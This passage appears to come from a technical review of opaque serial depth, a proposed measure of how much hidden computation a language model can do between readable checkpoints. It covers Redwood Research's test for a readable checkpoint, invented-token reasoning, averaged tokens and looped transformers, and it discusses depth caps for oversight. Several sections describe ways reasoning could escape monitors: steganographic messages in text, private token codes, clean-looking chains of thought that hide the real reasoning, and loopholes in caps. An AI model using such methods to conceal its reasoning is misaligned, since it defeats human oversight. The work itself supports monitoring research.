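Calculating depth by hand can take hours for a new design, and mistakes are easy to make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore released a program that does it in a few seconds. It works on models written in JAX, Google's software for numerical computing, which translates a model's code into a list of basic operations. The program calculates the depth of each operation and adds up the depths along the longest path. About 75 operations are enough for Gemma 3, and users have to supply a formula for any operation the program doesn't cover.

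For the Gemma 3 models, the calculator's results are about 28% higher than the hand calculations, mainly because it follows the code step by step and misses shortcuts. For example, suppose a neuron multiplies six numbers by weights, adds the results and then adds a constant. The calculator counts 1 level for the multiplication, 3 for the sum and 1 for the constant, for a total of 5. But a circuit can add the six products and the constant together in 3 levels, so the true depth is at most 4.

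Developers can run the program before training a model, but outsiders can run it only if they have the model's code.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the calculator to study mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. The researchers tested a simple mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters that uses about 11 billion of them for each token. Its depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. They concluded that a mixture-of-experts design probably reduces depth.

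Much of this difference comes from the number of layers, since the mixture has 28 and Gemma 3 12B has 48. At the same depth per layer, a 28-layer version of Gemma would have a depth of about 6,600. The mixture was also tested on 512 tokens and Gemma on 128,000, but this matters little. By the hand formula, shortening Gemma's context to 512 tokens would remove only 128 levels. Some of the remaining difference may come from the mixture's smaller width. Gemma 3 also has extra normalization steps, which add 50 levels to each layer by the hand count and which a simple model may lack.

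The comparison suggests that experts let developers build a large model with fewer layers by adding parameters side by side. It doesn't show that using experts makes any given layer shallower.

Later results from the same calculator even suggest the opposite. Engels and colleagues found a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the largest dense version. Google DeepMind's page on the models, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists 30 layers for the mixture-of-experts version and 60 for the dense one, so the mixture-of-experts version has about three times as much depth per layer.

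Engels and colleagues trace this to a sorting step. To save time, the program that runs the mixture of experts groups tokens by expert and later restores their original order. The calculator counts this sorting as depth, although the sorting doesn't affect the result and a shallower circuit could omit it. At the dense model's depth per layer, 30 layers would have a total depth of only about 6,900. The calculator's error can therefore be far larger than 28% on designs other than Gemma 3, and it can reverse a comparison.

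### Deciding what is interpretable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the choice of interpretable nodes a key limitation. For DiffusionGemma, this choice alone changes the bound by a factor of 26. They have no formal definition of interpretability but suggest two ways to judge it.

One way to check whether a node is readable is to test whether someone who reads it can answer questions about what the model is doing. The reader is usually another AI model, called a monitor, used as a cheaper substitute for a person. Researchers can secretly add a hint to some prompts and ask the monitor to tell from the chain of thought which prompts had it. They can also ask the monitor which steps led the model to a correct answer, or have it predict some property of the final response. A harder test is to search for prompts that make the model perform well while hiding something from the monitor. A wrong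 answer doesn't always mean that the node is unreadable, because the node may lack the relevant information.

The other way is to look at what training rewarded. A node is more likely to be readable if training pushed it to imitate human writing or to look good to people, and less likely if other pressures shaped it, such as reinforcement learning on difficult problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the pressure from reinforcement learning is still weak enough for current chains of thought to remain readable, but that much more of it could make them unreadable.

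People who judge interpretability by a model's training can still disagree. Some experimental models feed back a weighted mixture of several possible next tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as interpretable because they are still made of tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter rule that counts them as opaque. If such a model reasons for 1,000 steps, its opaque depth is one pass if the mixtures count as interpretable and 1,000 passes if they don't.

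Engels and colleagues tried to answer the question for DiffusionGemma by experiment. They limited the internal numbers passed between steps to representing only the eight most likely tokens for each position, and the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. Scores also did not fall when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Most of these tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text. This is good evidence that the model mainly passes along guesses about its final wording, although Engels and colleagues say that the argument is not conclusive. Further reinforcement learning could also change what information the numbers contain.

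Even a readable node shows only the model's result at that point. If one draft from a diffusion model gives the answer 8 and the next gives 7, a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why. A chain of thought often includes the reasons, because it imitates the way people write out their reasoning, but the measure does not account for this.

The measure also counts every step equally, however little it does. Sheffield and colleagues count about 100 levels for each of two normalization procedures in every layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, which adds up to about 12,200 levels over 61 layers. Each procedure works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it couldn't hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in the definition and suggest that developers explain such exceptions case by case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise suggest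 that, for practical decisions, experts may need to judge which circuits are reasonable to count.

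## Redwood Research's test for a readable checkpoint

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let whoever applies their measure choose which points count as readable. This would weaken a rule for several companies, because a developer could lower a model's depth just by declaring more of it readable. In September 2026 Redwood Research published a more specific test, which Sheffield and colleagues restated in a November paper. Text counts as a checkpoint only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which depends on four conditions about how the developer builds and trains the model. The longest chain of hidden computation between such checkpoints is the model's NLS depth.

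None of the conditions requires people to be able to read the text, so developers can apply the test before training begins. But a model can pass and still write text that nobody understands.

### The four conditions

The first condition is that the model has learned to imitate material people understand, and that the checkpoint consists of such imitations. A language model that has learned to predict human writing starts out using words roughly as people do. Code, structured data, images and audio also qualify. A memory made of stored internal numbers does not, because nobody trained those numbers to resemble anything people understand.

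Text written by other models also qualifies, so developers can train one model on another's chains of thought. But a model with a lot of hidden depth might work out how to conceal messages in text, and a shallower model could then learn the method from its transcripts, even if it could never have found it alone. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to disclose when they train on the output of a high-depth model, but the shallower model's NLS depth stays low.

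The model's set of possible outputs also can't grow after this initial training, except for markers to which a person has given a clear meaning, such as the end of a text. Anything else added later has no inherited meaning, and training will give it whatever meaning is most useful to the model. This excludes the design that Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested at Microsoft in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Their model writes an ordinary token at each step, but the next pass receives a blend of that token and the previous hidden state. The text stays readable, but information can also pass through the hidden states from the first step to the last.

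Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't increase the order of the total serial depth, since an ordinary transformer with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens already performs a chain of about *T* × *L* steps. But the opaque depth rises from about *L* to about *T* × *L*, because the chain no longer has to pass through a written token after every *L* steps. Developers still have a reason to want the design, because at 1 billion parameters it matched or approached ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, with less than 1% more computation per token.

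Developers also can't rewire or retrain the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data, because they could then use the ordinary vocabulary as a code. This condition excludes the natural language autoencoder system described earlier, which writes hidden states as long passages of English and then decodes them. It also excludes a model that samples several tokens and feeds in the sum of their embeddings, because the sum no longer means "this word comes next", even though each token is an ordinary word. Whether text counts as a checkpoint can therefore depend on what the system does with it afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed. It may change how a model uses words, but there is no reason to expect it to turn them into a code for hidden states.

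The last condition is that gradients don't pass back through the checkpoint. Training uses gradients to work out how a small change to each number in a network would affect the network's error. In an ordinary model, gradients from later passes stop at the token, because the model either picks a word or doesn't, and it can't try a slightly different version of the word. Reinforcement learning can make a word more or less likely, but it can't change the word itself. If gradients passed back through the checkpoint, training could gradually adjust its contents to help the next pass, whether or not a reader could still understand them.

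Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this one, but they list it separately because they consider such gradients an especially likely way for a checkpoint to become unreadable. Images are the clearest example because they already consist of continuous numbers. A model may draw images as part of its reasoning and still pass, but if gradients ran through the images, the images could drift until they no longer looked like anything. The condition also excludes some forms of test-time training, in which a model updates its own weights while it works on a task. In the excluded forms, developers run gradients through the weight updates, which trains the model to store useful information in its weights.

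### A formula and a worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean that each logarithm is rounded up to a whole number. Most of the depth comes from sums. Each layer has four sums whose length is the model's width or a multiple of it, and one sum over the tokens in the context. The 17 covers the remaining levels, with seven for comparing attention vectors of 128 numbers, two for a part of the layer that is four times as wide as the others, and eight for smaller operations.

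Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the model's depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. If the developer lets it run more than once before it has to write a token, the depth is multiplied by the number of passes:

| How the model runs | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Once per written token | 5,160 |
| Whole model four times per token | 20,640 |
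| Eight passes between written tokens | 41,280 |
| 1,000 passes between written tokens | 5.16 million |

Doubling the model's width would add only 240 levels, and doubling its context would add 60. A limit on depth therefore mainly restricts the number of layers and passes.

### Why the raw number needs a comparison

The bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 or 4,490, depending on the counting convention. Most of the model's layers have a depth of 73 by Sheffield and colleagues' count and 169 by the older one. Much of the gap comes from normalization, which takes up 82 levels per layer in the older count and at most 10 in the newer one. Sheffield and colleagues also pack two 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit input, which saves a level in many of the sums.

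Both figures are valid upper bounds. By the older formula, the 60-layer model would have a depth of 199 per layer, or 11,940 in total, if it used Gemma's normalization steps. A fixed legal limit of 10,000 would ban the model under that formula but permit it under the other.

Ratios are much more stable. The 60-layer model is about 2.6 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B by the newer count and about 2.7 times by the older one. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the depth of models with secret architectures as a multiple of a public model's depth. The developer should calculate both depths in the same way and put similar effort into tightening each bound. Otherwise, a company could compare a tight bound for its own model with a loose one for the public model, and outsiders could not tell. Redwood Research has separately proposed opaque serial depth as a baseline for company reports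 on architecture.

### Slow growth in ordinary models

Depth has grown slowly in open models. Redwood Research finds that it rises roughly with the fourth root of a model's active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, so a model with 16 times as many would be about twice as deep. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

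To project the growth in depth, Redwood Research uses the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which the number of active parameters should grow with the square root of training compute. Depth would then grow with the eighth root of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. Developers may find it worthwhile to add layers somewhat faster.

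On this trend, running a whole model twice per token adds as much depth as three or four years of ordinary growth, and running it 1,000 times adds more than 30 years' worth. A limit of 34,000, twice the highest figure for an open model, would leave ordinary transformers plenty of room and easily exclude the 1,000-pass design, but it would also permit the 60-layer model with four passes per token. NLS depth therefore can't distinguish a model that repeats its layers a few times from an ordinary model with many layers, and a developer who wanted to ban all repetition would need an explicit rule against it.

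### Garbled reasoning and invented tokens

Reinforcement learning can turn a chain of thought into shorthand that people struggle to follow. Sheffield and colleagues would still count this text as a checkpoint, because nobody can predict before training how garbled it will be. They also suspect that reasoning will be easier to keep readable in models that can't do much without writing. Because garbled text counts, a low NLS depth guarantees that a model writes often, but not that a monitor can often learn something from the text.

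A vocabulary invented for the model fails the test, even if its tokens are few and discrete. In *Thinking Without Words*, for example, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens with random embeddings to existing models. A model could write up to 128 of these tokens in place of English reasoning before answering a question.

To give the invented tokens a use, the researchers first trained the model on sequences containing a problem, a written solution, some invented tokens and the answer. The model could use the written solution when producing the invented tokens, but only the problem and those tokens when producing the answer, so any information it needed from the solution had to pass through the tokens. The researchers then trained the model to write the tokens from the problem alone. After three rounds of this, they used reinforcement learning to reward token sequences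 that led to good answers.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% this way and averaged 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. With English reasoning and similar reinforcement learning, it scored 92.6% and averaged 1,671 tokens. Shuffling the invented tokens lowered its score by about 8 percentage points, which suggests that their order carried information. None of the invented tokens is a checkpoint under Redwood Research's test, so a full sequence multiplies the hidden depth by about 128. For the 60-layer model, the hidden depth would be about 660,000.

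The invented tokens did not necessarily do 128 steps of difficult reasoning. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics contest, the same model used an average of 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of those could be invented, so at least 3,310 were ordinary text in the answer, where the model could still work through the problem. It scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for English reasoning. The experiment shows that a short private code can replace much of the writing on easier problems, but it doesn't show this for hard ones.

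Ramji and colleagues also tested a method that gradually removes the written steps and trains the model to do them inside its passes. It scored 88.6% on the 500 problems with an average of 169 tokens. A reader would see about as little reasoning as with the invented tokens, but the NLS depth stays at one pass because the method adds neither layers nor new outputs. That makes sense for a limit on depth, since the steps now have to fit within a fixed number of layers. But it also means reasoning can disappear from the text without changing the NLS depth.

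### Averaged tokens

A model can use a weighted average of several tokens' embeddings as its next input, instead of choosing one token. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) did this without extra training in *Soft Thinking*. If a model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "subtract" 40%, its next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "subtract". They hoped this would let the model follow both paths at once. On the open model QwQ-32B, the method raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests from 83.8% to 86.3%.

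Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as readable. Sheffield and colleagues are stricter because pretraining did not include such inputs.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, provide evidence for the lenient view. They found that a model predicted nearly the same thing after an averaged input as after the most likely token alone. When they traced 60–40 mixtures through the layers, both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers, but the less likely one then faded. A reader who saw only the top token at each step would therefore miss little. Wu and colleagues also found that the basic method usually did worse than ordinary sampling, with average scores falling by 2 to 6 points on three models, including QwQ-32B. Zhang and colleagues used a different set of tests and also ended the reasoning early when the model became confident.

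The argument for the strict view is that further training could teach a model to use the parts of the mixture that today's models mostly ignore. Wu and colleagues improved on ordinary sampling by adding randomness to the mixtures, and *SofT-GRPO* (2025) describes a way to apply reinforcement learning to them. A rule that developers apply before training can't depend on how a model uses its inputs afterwards, so the strict ruling is safer for Redwood Research's purpose. But it probably greatly overstates the hidden reasoning in existing models that average tokens without extra training.

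### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3

The depth count can also mislead when everyone agrees on the checkpoints. Much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high count comes from the small normalization procedures described earlier, which account for about 12,200 levels but are too simple to hide any reasoning. Redwood Research reports that the longest path would be 25% shorter without them. Other operations run alongside them, which probably explains why the drop isn't larger. At least 9,150 levels would remain, or 150 per layer, compared with 86 in the worked example. Even with this error corrected, the model doesn't look like a standard transformer.

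One possible fix is to allow larger gates. Each procedure works on 16 numbers of 32 bits, or 512 bits in total, so a gate with two 256-bit inputs could do the whole calculation in one step. But a small learned part of the network might also fit into a single gate, which would hide real computation by counting it as one level. To prevent this, the definition would have to treat the learned weights as inputs instead of building them into the gates. A similar procedure on a larger table would also still be too big for the gate. Redwood Research suggests that a better measure might give more weight to paths that do more computation.

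Kimi-K3, another open Chinese model, is harder to judge. It replaces some ordinary attention with layers that update a running memory at each token. A circuit can combine these updates in pairs, as with Mamba, but each update multiplies the memory by a matrix. Combining two matrices requires additional sums, which make every round of pairing deeper.

Redwood Research considers the extra depth a moderate concern, though probably a smaller one than the same depth from stacked layers. Kimi-K3 is also the only recent open model that clearly breaks with the slow trend. The two models therefore have high figures for different reasons, which call for different responses, and a reviewer has to look at the architecture to tell which reason applies. The factors involved are much smaller than in a switch to hundreds of hidden passes, so these judgments matter mainly when the limit is strict.

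### Other possible rules

Sheffield and colleagues also consider simpler tests for a checkpoint. The table below shows how these tests would classify the main designs. Some entries are inferred from how the designs work rather than stated explicitly.

| Design | Redwood Research's test | Cap on bits alone | Ban on gradients alone | Redwood Research's test plus legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear written reasoning | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
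| Garbled written reasoning | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Invented tokens | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Averaged tokens, no extra training | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | Passes | Fails | Passes | Depends on the drafts |
| Hidden states fed back and trained with gradients | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A cap on bits would limit how much information each pass can send to the next. It is the easiest rule to state formally, because it doesn't require judging how training changed the tokens' meaning. But it would wrongly favor invented tokens over ordinary ones. Each of Ramji and colleagues' 64 invented tokens carries at most 6 bits, while an ordinary token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16.6. Sheffield and colleagues think the rule might still catch the designs that companies are most likely to adopt, since feeding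 back hidden states may become worthwhile at a smaller training scale than inventing tokens.

The cap also has a loophole. A model could do a large amount of work in one pass, store the result in its cache and then release it a token at a time over thousands of passes that use very little computation. Each pass would stay under the cap, but the system would behave as if there were no cap. Closing the loophole would take another rule, such as a limit on how much more computation any token can use than the average token. Robots might then need exemptions, since controlling a body in real time can require passes of very different lengths.

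Developers could instead add a cap on tokens per pass to the existing conditions, so that a model may write a sentence in one pass but not 10,000 tokens. This would exclude text diffusion, which Sheffield and colleagues expect to be harder to follow than ordinary reasoning even when every draft consists of words. But a very tight cap might lead a model to pack hidden meaning into its few tokens.

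A ban on gradients alone would be simple to check in the training code. It would exclude hidden states that developers shape through many passes at once, but it would allow averaged tokens that need no training. Developers could also get around the ban with another method that searches for small, useful changes to the checkpoint. Nobody knows how much of the advantage of hidden reasoning depends on gradients, so developers might still find hidden reasoning worthwhile without them.

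Requiring the text to stay legible is closest to what a monitor needs. If garbling mostly comes from random drift, light pressure toward normal English might be enough to prevent it. But the requirement would give companies a reason to directly train the chain of thought to look clean, and a model could learn to write neat English that no longer reflects its reasoning. Developers also couldn't tell in advance how much pressure they would need or whether a planned model would comply. They would have the same trouble with a requirement that the model work equally well from paraphrased text. Sheffield and colleagues lean weakly against a legibility requirement and prefer to measure legibility separately.

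## Looped transformers with a fixed number of passes per token

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times, with the same weights, before it produces each token. This deepens its hidden computation without adding parameters. Developers can easily count the loops and stop after any number of them, so looped models provide unusually direct evidence of how much a limit on depth would reduce performance.

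### How Huginn works

Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, stores only eight layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, arranged them in three groups. Two opening layers (*P*) turn the text into hidden states, four middle layers form a block (*R*) that the model repeats, and two closing layers (*C*) turn the result into a prediction of the next token. With *r* loops, the model computes:

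- *e* = *P*(text)
- *s*₀ = random numbers
- *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* from 1 to *r*
- prediction = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

The block receives *e* again at every loop because the repeated computation would otherwise be unstable.

During training, the researchers drew the number of loops at random, with a mean of 32. Most draws were below the mean, but a few were far above it. The block therefore learned to work at many loop counts, and whoever runs the finished model can choose how many loops to use. To save memory, the researchers ran gradients back through only the last eight loops.

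### From a limit on loops to a limit on depth

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a simple formula for how many layers a token passes through:

effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

Huginn runs each token through 4 + 4*r* layers in a row, where *r* is the number of loops, or 132 layers at 32 loops. A cap of eight loops would limit it to 36 layers per token, however much text it wrote. The number of layers in a row is the same whether a model runs the whole stack and then starts again, or runs each layer twice before moving to the next.

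Sheffield and colleagues' approximate formula for NLS depth gives 81 levels for a layer of Huginn's width and context length. That comes to about 2,900 levels at eight loops, 10,700 at 32 and 21,100 at 64. The true bounds would be somewhat higher, because Huginn has extra normalization steps and an operation that mixes *e* back in at each loop.

The limit holds for a whole answer only if each loop reads cached results from the same loop or earlier ones. Some methods of sharing the cache between loops break this condition.

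### More loops at the same size

The table shows Huginn's accuracy in percent on four multiple-choice tests. Random guessing would give 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on the others.

| Loops | Layers run | ARC-Easy (school science) | SciQ (science facts) | MMLU (exams in many subjects) | WinoGrande (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2 | 84.8 | 23.3 | 55.2 |
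| 8 | 36 | 66.1 | 91.5 | 24.9 | 55.6 |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4 | 93.6 | 29.2 | 57.8 |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9 | 93.5 | 31.4 | 59.4 |

Huginn made about 90% of its total gain on ARC-Easy and nearly all of its gain on SciQ in the first eight loops, but almost all of its gain on MMLU came later. On a harder set of science questions, accuracy leveled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, and after about 32 when it contained 25 to 50.

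On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn solved none with one loop and 34.8% with 32, even though it could write out its steps in both cases. A version with weights averaged from many points in training reached 38.6% with 64 loops, but the averaging also contributed to that gain.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn that ran the middle block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the single-pass version solved 1.8% of the GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 9.0%. Both models had the same number of parameters, but Huginn ran 132 layers per token on average and the single-pass version ran eight. Training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Its scores were far below what a model trained with that much computation can achieve, and were roughly comparable to those of OLMo-7B, an early open model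 with 7 billion parameters.

Ouro, a later family of looped models, repeats its entire stack four times. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one version with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers and another with 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, then ran both with up to eight loops. The MMLU scores below come from the base models. The scores on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in mathematics and science, come from versions that write out their reasoning.

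| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B | OlympiadBench, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

The second loop adds 16 to 19 points on MMLU, and the fourth adds about one. With four loops, the larger model scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with three times as many parameters, on OlympiadBench (76.4% against 75.3%), but much lower on the 2025 AIME (50.3% against 66.7%). The two models were trained on different data, so these results can't isolate the effect of looping.

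Zhu and colleagues also tested where the gains come from. They trained small looped and ordinary models to memorize invented biographies, and both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. Looping therefore doesn't let a model store more facts, but it does help the model combine them.

### Looping at equal computation

A model that loops four times uses about four times as much computation per token as the same model with one pass. A developer with a fixed computing budget could use that computation for a larger ordinary model instead, so comparisons between models of equal size tend to overstate how much capping the number of passes would reduce performance.

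Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared models that all ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary model had 20 different layers. The looped models had two opening layers, two closing layers and, between them, a block of eight, four or two layers that ran two, four or eight times respectively. Across 116 training runs, the looped models predicted text less well than the ordinary model for the same training computation, and the gap grew with the number of loops.

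They found that a block repeated *r* times is equivalent to about *r*^0.46 different blocks. The second loop therefore adds about 0.38 of a block, the fourth 0.23 and the eighth 0.16, although each takes as much computation as a full block. In their example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. Because all the models had the same depth, this also suggests that, with this recipe, a developer limited to a fixed depth would do better to use different layers than repeated ones.

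Schwethelm and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding parallel channels to carry information between loops. The exponent rose to 0.65, and the model with two loops matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. They did not give the ordinary model the same kind of improvement.

Their looped models also had far fewer parameters than the ordinary ones, which may account for some of the loss. *SMELT* (2026) removes this difference by using mixture-of-experts models. Its looped models are narrower, to compensate for the extra layers they run, and have more experts, to restore the number of parameters. The key-value caches are also nearly the same size. The table gives results for small models of this kind that repeated the middle 6 of their 12 layers.

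| Times through the middle layers | Layers run | Prediction error (lower is better) | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.9445 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 18 | 1.9257 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.9385 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.9360 | 27.3 |

Two loops worked best because each further loop required a narrower model. In larger experiments, with models of up to 54 billion parameters, looping twice reduced the training computation needed to reach a given prediction error by 6.8% to 18.0%.

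The looped model's gain came from its extra depth. A looped model that ran only 12 layers in total had an error of 1.9591, which was worse than the ordinary 12-layer model. An ordinary model with 18 different layers was also worse than the 12-layer model, with an error of 1.9542. Looping seems to make additional depth useful when adding different layers no longer helps.

Loopie, a larger looped model, also uses two loops. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, compared a 20-billion-parameter version with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model based on the design of Qwen3. Loopie did worse at first, but did better from about 600 billion tokens until the comparison ended at 800 billion. The researchers gave both models the same training time, in which they estimate that Loopie's layers did about 1.42 times as much computation as the ordinary model's. This was possible because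 storing fewer layers freed memory for larger batches. Loopie runs each of its 27 layers twice, which gives it a depth of 54 layers, compared with 48 for the ordinary model.

Looping may help more with reasoning than these averages suggest. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that looped models with few parameters can match ordinary models on reasoning problems at equal computation. Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect on nested arithmetic problems with 24 operations, which the models had to solve without writing any steps. A model with 12 different layers got 34.8% right. A model with two layers repeated six times got 78.0%, and one with three layers repeated four times got 92.2%.

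All three of those models run 12 layers, so two systems with the same number of hidden steps can do very different amounts of hidden reasoning. But the task is artificial and requires very little stored knowledge. On mathematics word problems, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models, and they consider the effect on reasoning unresolved.

### Looping and writing

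A loop cap doesn't limit how much text a model can write, so how much the cap reduces performance also depends on whether more writing can replace the lost loops.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) instructed Huginn not to write out its reasoning on GSM8K and then increased the number of loops. Accuracy stayed well below the 24.9% (strict grading) and 38.1% (more flexible grading) that Huginn achieved with written reasoning.

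This may be because writing text lets Huginn run more layers in a row. If it writes 200 tokens at 32 loops each, its computation can pass through 200 × 132 = 26,400 layers in sequence. Without the text, it would need about 6,600 loops before its first token to match that, but its accuracy levels off long before then. Huginn is a small, fairly old research model that wasn't trained to solve long problems in its loops, so a model trained to do so might do better.

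With one loop, the smaller Ouro model solved only 2.2% of the OlympiadBench problems, even though it could write out its reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model of similar size, solved 56.4% with one pass per token and written reasoning. Ouro's score was low mostly because the model had learned to rely on its later loops, so the result is weak evidence that writing is a poor substitute for loops. To measure how much a cap on loops lowers performance, researchers need to train a model under that cap, because cutting loops from a finished model exaggerates the loss.

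### Instability at higher loop counts

Looped models become harder to train as the number of loops grows. Geiping and colleagues' first two attempts to train Huginn failed. In the first, the hidden states for all tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. The third attempt succeeded after they changed the normalization and lowered the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops but cut the number to four after sudden jumps in its error.

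Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, tested small looped models with different numbers of loops. With three loops, their plain 12-layer model averaged 41.7% on five tests. The average fell to 37.3% with six loops and 24.9% with nine. The researchers identified wide gradient swings early in training and hidden states that grew with each loop as warning signs. The growth in hidden states is consistent with a repeated block amplifying its own output.

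The proposed remedy gives every layer, not just the first, access to the previous loop's result. Each layer uses that result to decide which information to retrieve through attention, but does not add it directly to the hidden state, which keeps the values there from growing out of control. The longest hidden chain stays the same length. With this design, average accuracy rose from 41.5% at three loops to 42.9% at six and 43.4% at nine. At 12 loops, training remained stable but performance declined.

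These gains are small compared with those from a simpler remedy. A model that only added the original input back in at each loop, much as Huginn does, averaged 43.2% with three loops. The new design with three times as many loops raised the best average by only 0.2 points.

Other researchers have made higher loop counts easier to train. *Loop-μP* (2026) shrinks each loop's contribution as the number of loops grows, so developers can reuse the same training settings. *LoopMTP* (2026) reports that its model keeps getting better at predicting text as loops are added. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) finds that up to 16 loops help in every design it tested, though with diminishing returns. The last two results hold the number of parameters fixed, so they don't show that many loops are a good use of computation.

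### How cheap a low cap would be

A developer limited mainly by training computation might lose nothing by capping a model at two loops. In SMELT's comparison, three and four loops did worse than two, and Gao and colleagues also chose two because the gains from further loops shrank rapidly. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, describes the same choice in Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that more loops helped only a little and made training slower and less stable.

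A complete ban on looping would sacrifice more. According to SMELT's figures, the loss would be 7% to 18% of training computation. If training computation grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an 18% saving equals about six weeks of growth. The saving increased with scale in SMELT's experiments, but these used far less computation than leading models need, so it could be larger or smaller at the frontier. OpenAI has not confirmed news reports that its GPT-6 Astra uses looping, but its use there would be consistent with some benefit at that scale.

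A cap would be a greater disadvantage where memory is scarce, such as on a phone, because a developer who can't fit more parameters onto the device may want to use more loops instead. SMELT also cites a finding by Prairie and colleagues that, for a model of fixed size, the best number of loops increases with the training budget. But loops use memory too. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard systems store a separate set of keys and values for each loop, so eight loops need eight times as much cache as one, and the model also takes longer to produce each token.

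More loops may also make hidden states harder to inspect. In *Loop as a Bridge* (2026), a model became better at checking answers in writing as the number of loops increased, but a simple classifier that read its hidden states became gradually less accurate. A low cap on loops might therefore help people who monitor a model's internal states as well as those who read its text.

### Limits set in training and limits set at inference

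A developer can train a model with many loops and then limit how many it runs in use. In Huginn, this limit is a single setting that anyone with the weights can change. Raising it from eight loops to 32 increases the model's MMLU score from 24.9% to 31.4% with no further training. If a company raises the limit on its own servers, users may notice only slower or more expensive answers.

A limit on loops is harder to exceed when it is built into training, because the model's weights adapt to it. When Zhu and colleagues ran the larger Ouro model with eight loops instead of the four it had trained on, its OlympiadBench score fell from 76.4% to 39.3%. Fu and colleagues found that each of their stabilized models did best at the number of loops used in training, and that a model trained with nine loops got much worse when run with 12.

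The protection varies, however. The smaller Ouro model did slightly better on OlympiadBench with five loops than with four. On MMLU, both base models lost only two to three points when they ran twice as many loops as in training. A model that loses so little could still do much more hidden computation than its developer intended.

Some looped models vary the number of loops by token. Ouro has a component that estimates after each loop whether to stop, and on MMLU it reached about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% for all four. Stopping early saves computation, but a low average doesn't limit depth, because the model can still use every loop on the tokens where it matters most. A rule to limit depth would have to set a maximum for each token. Raschka notes, however, that Ouro's published code always runs all four loops and then selects which result to use.

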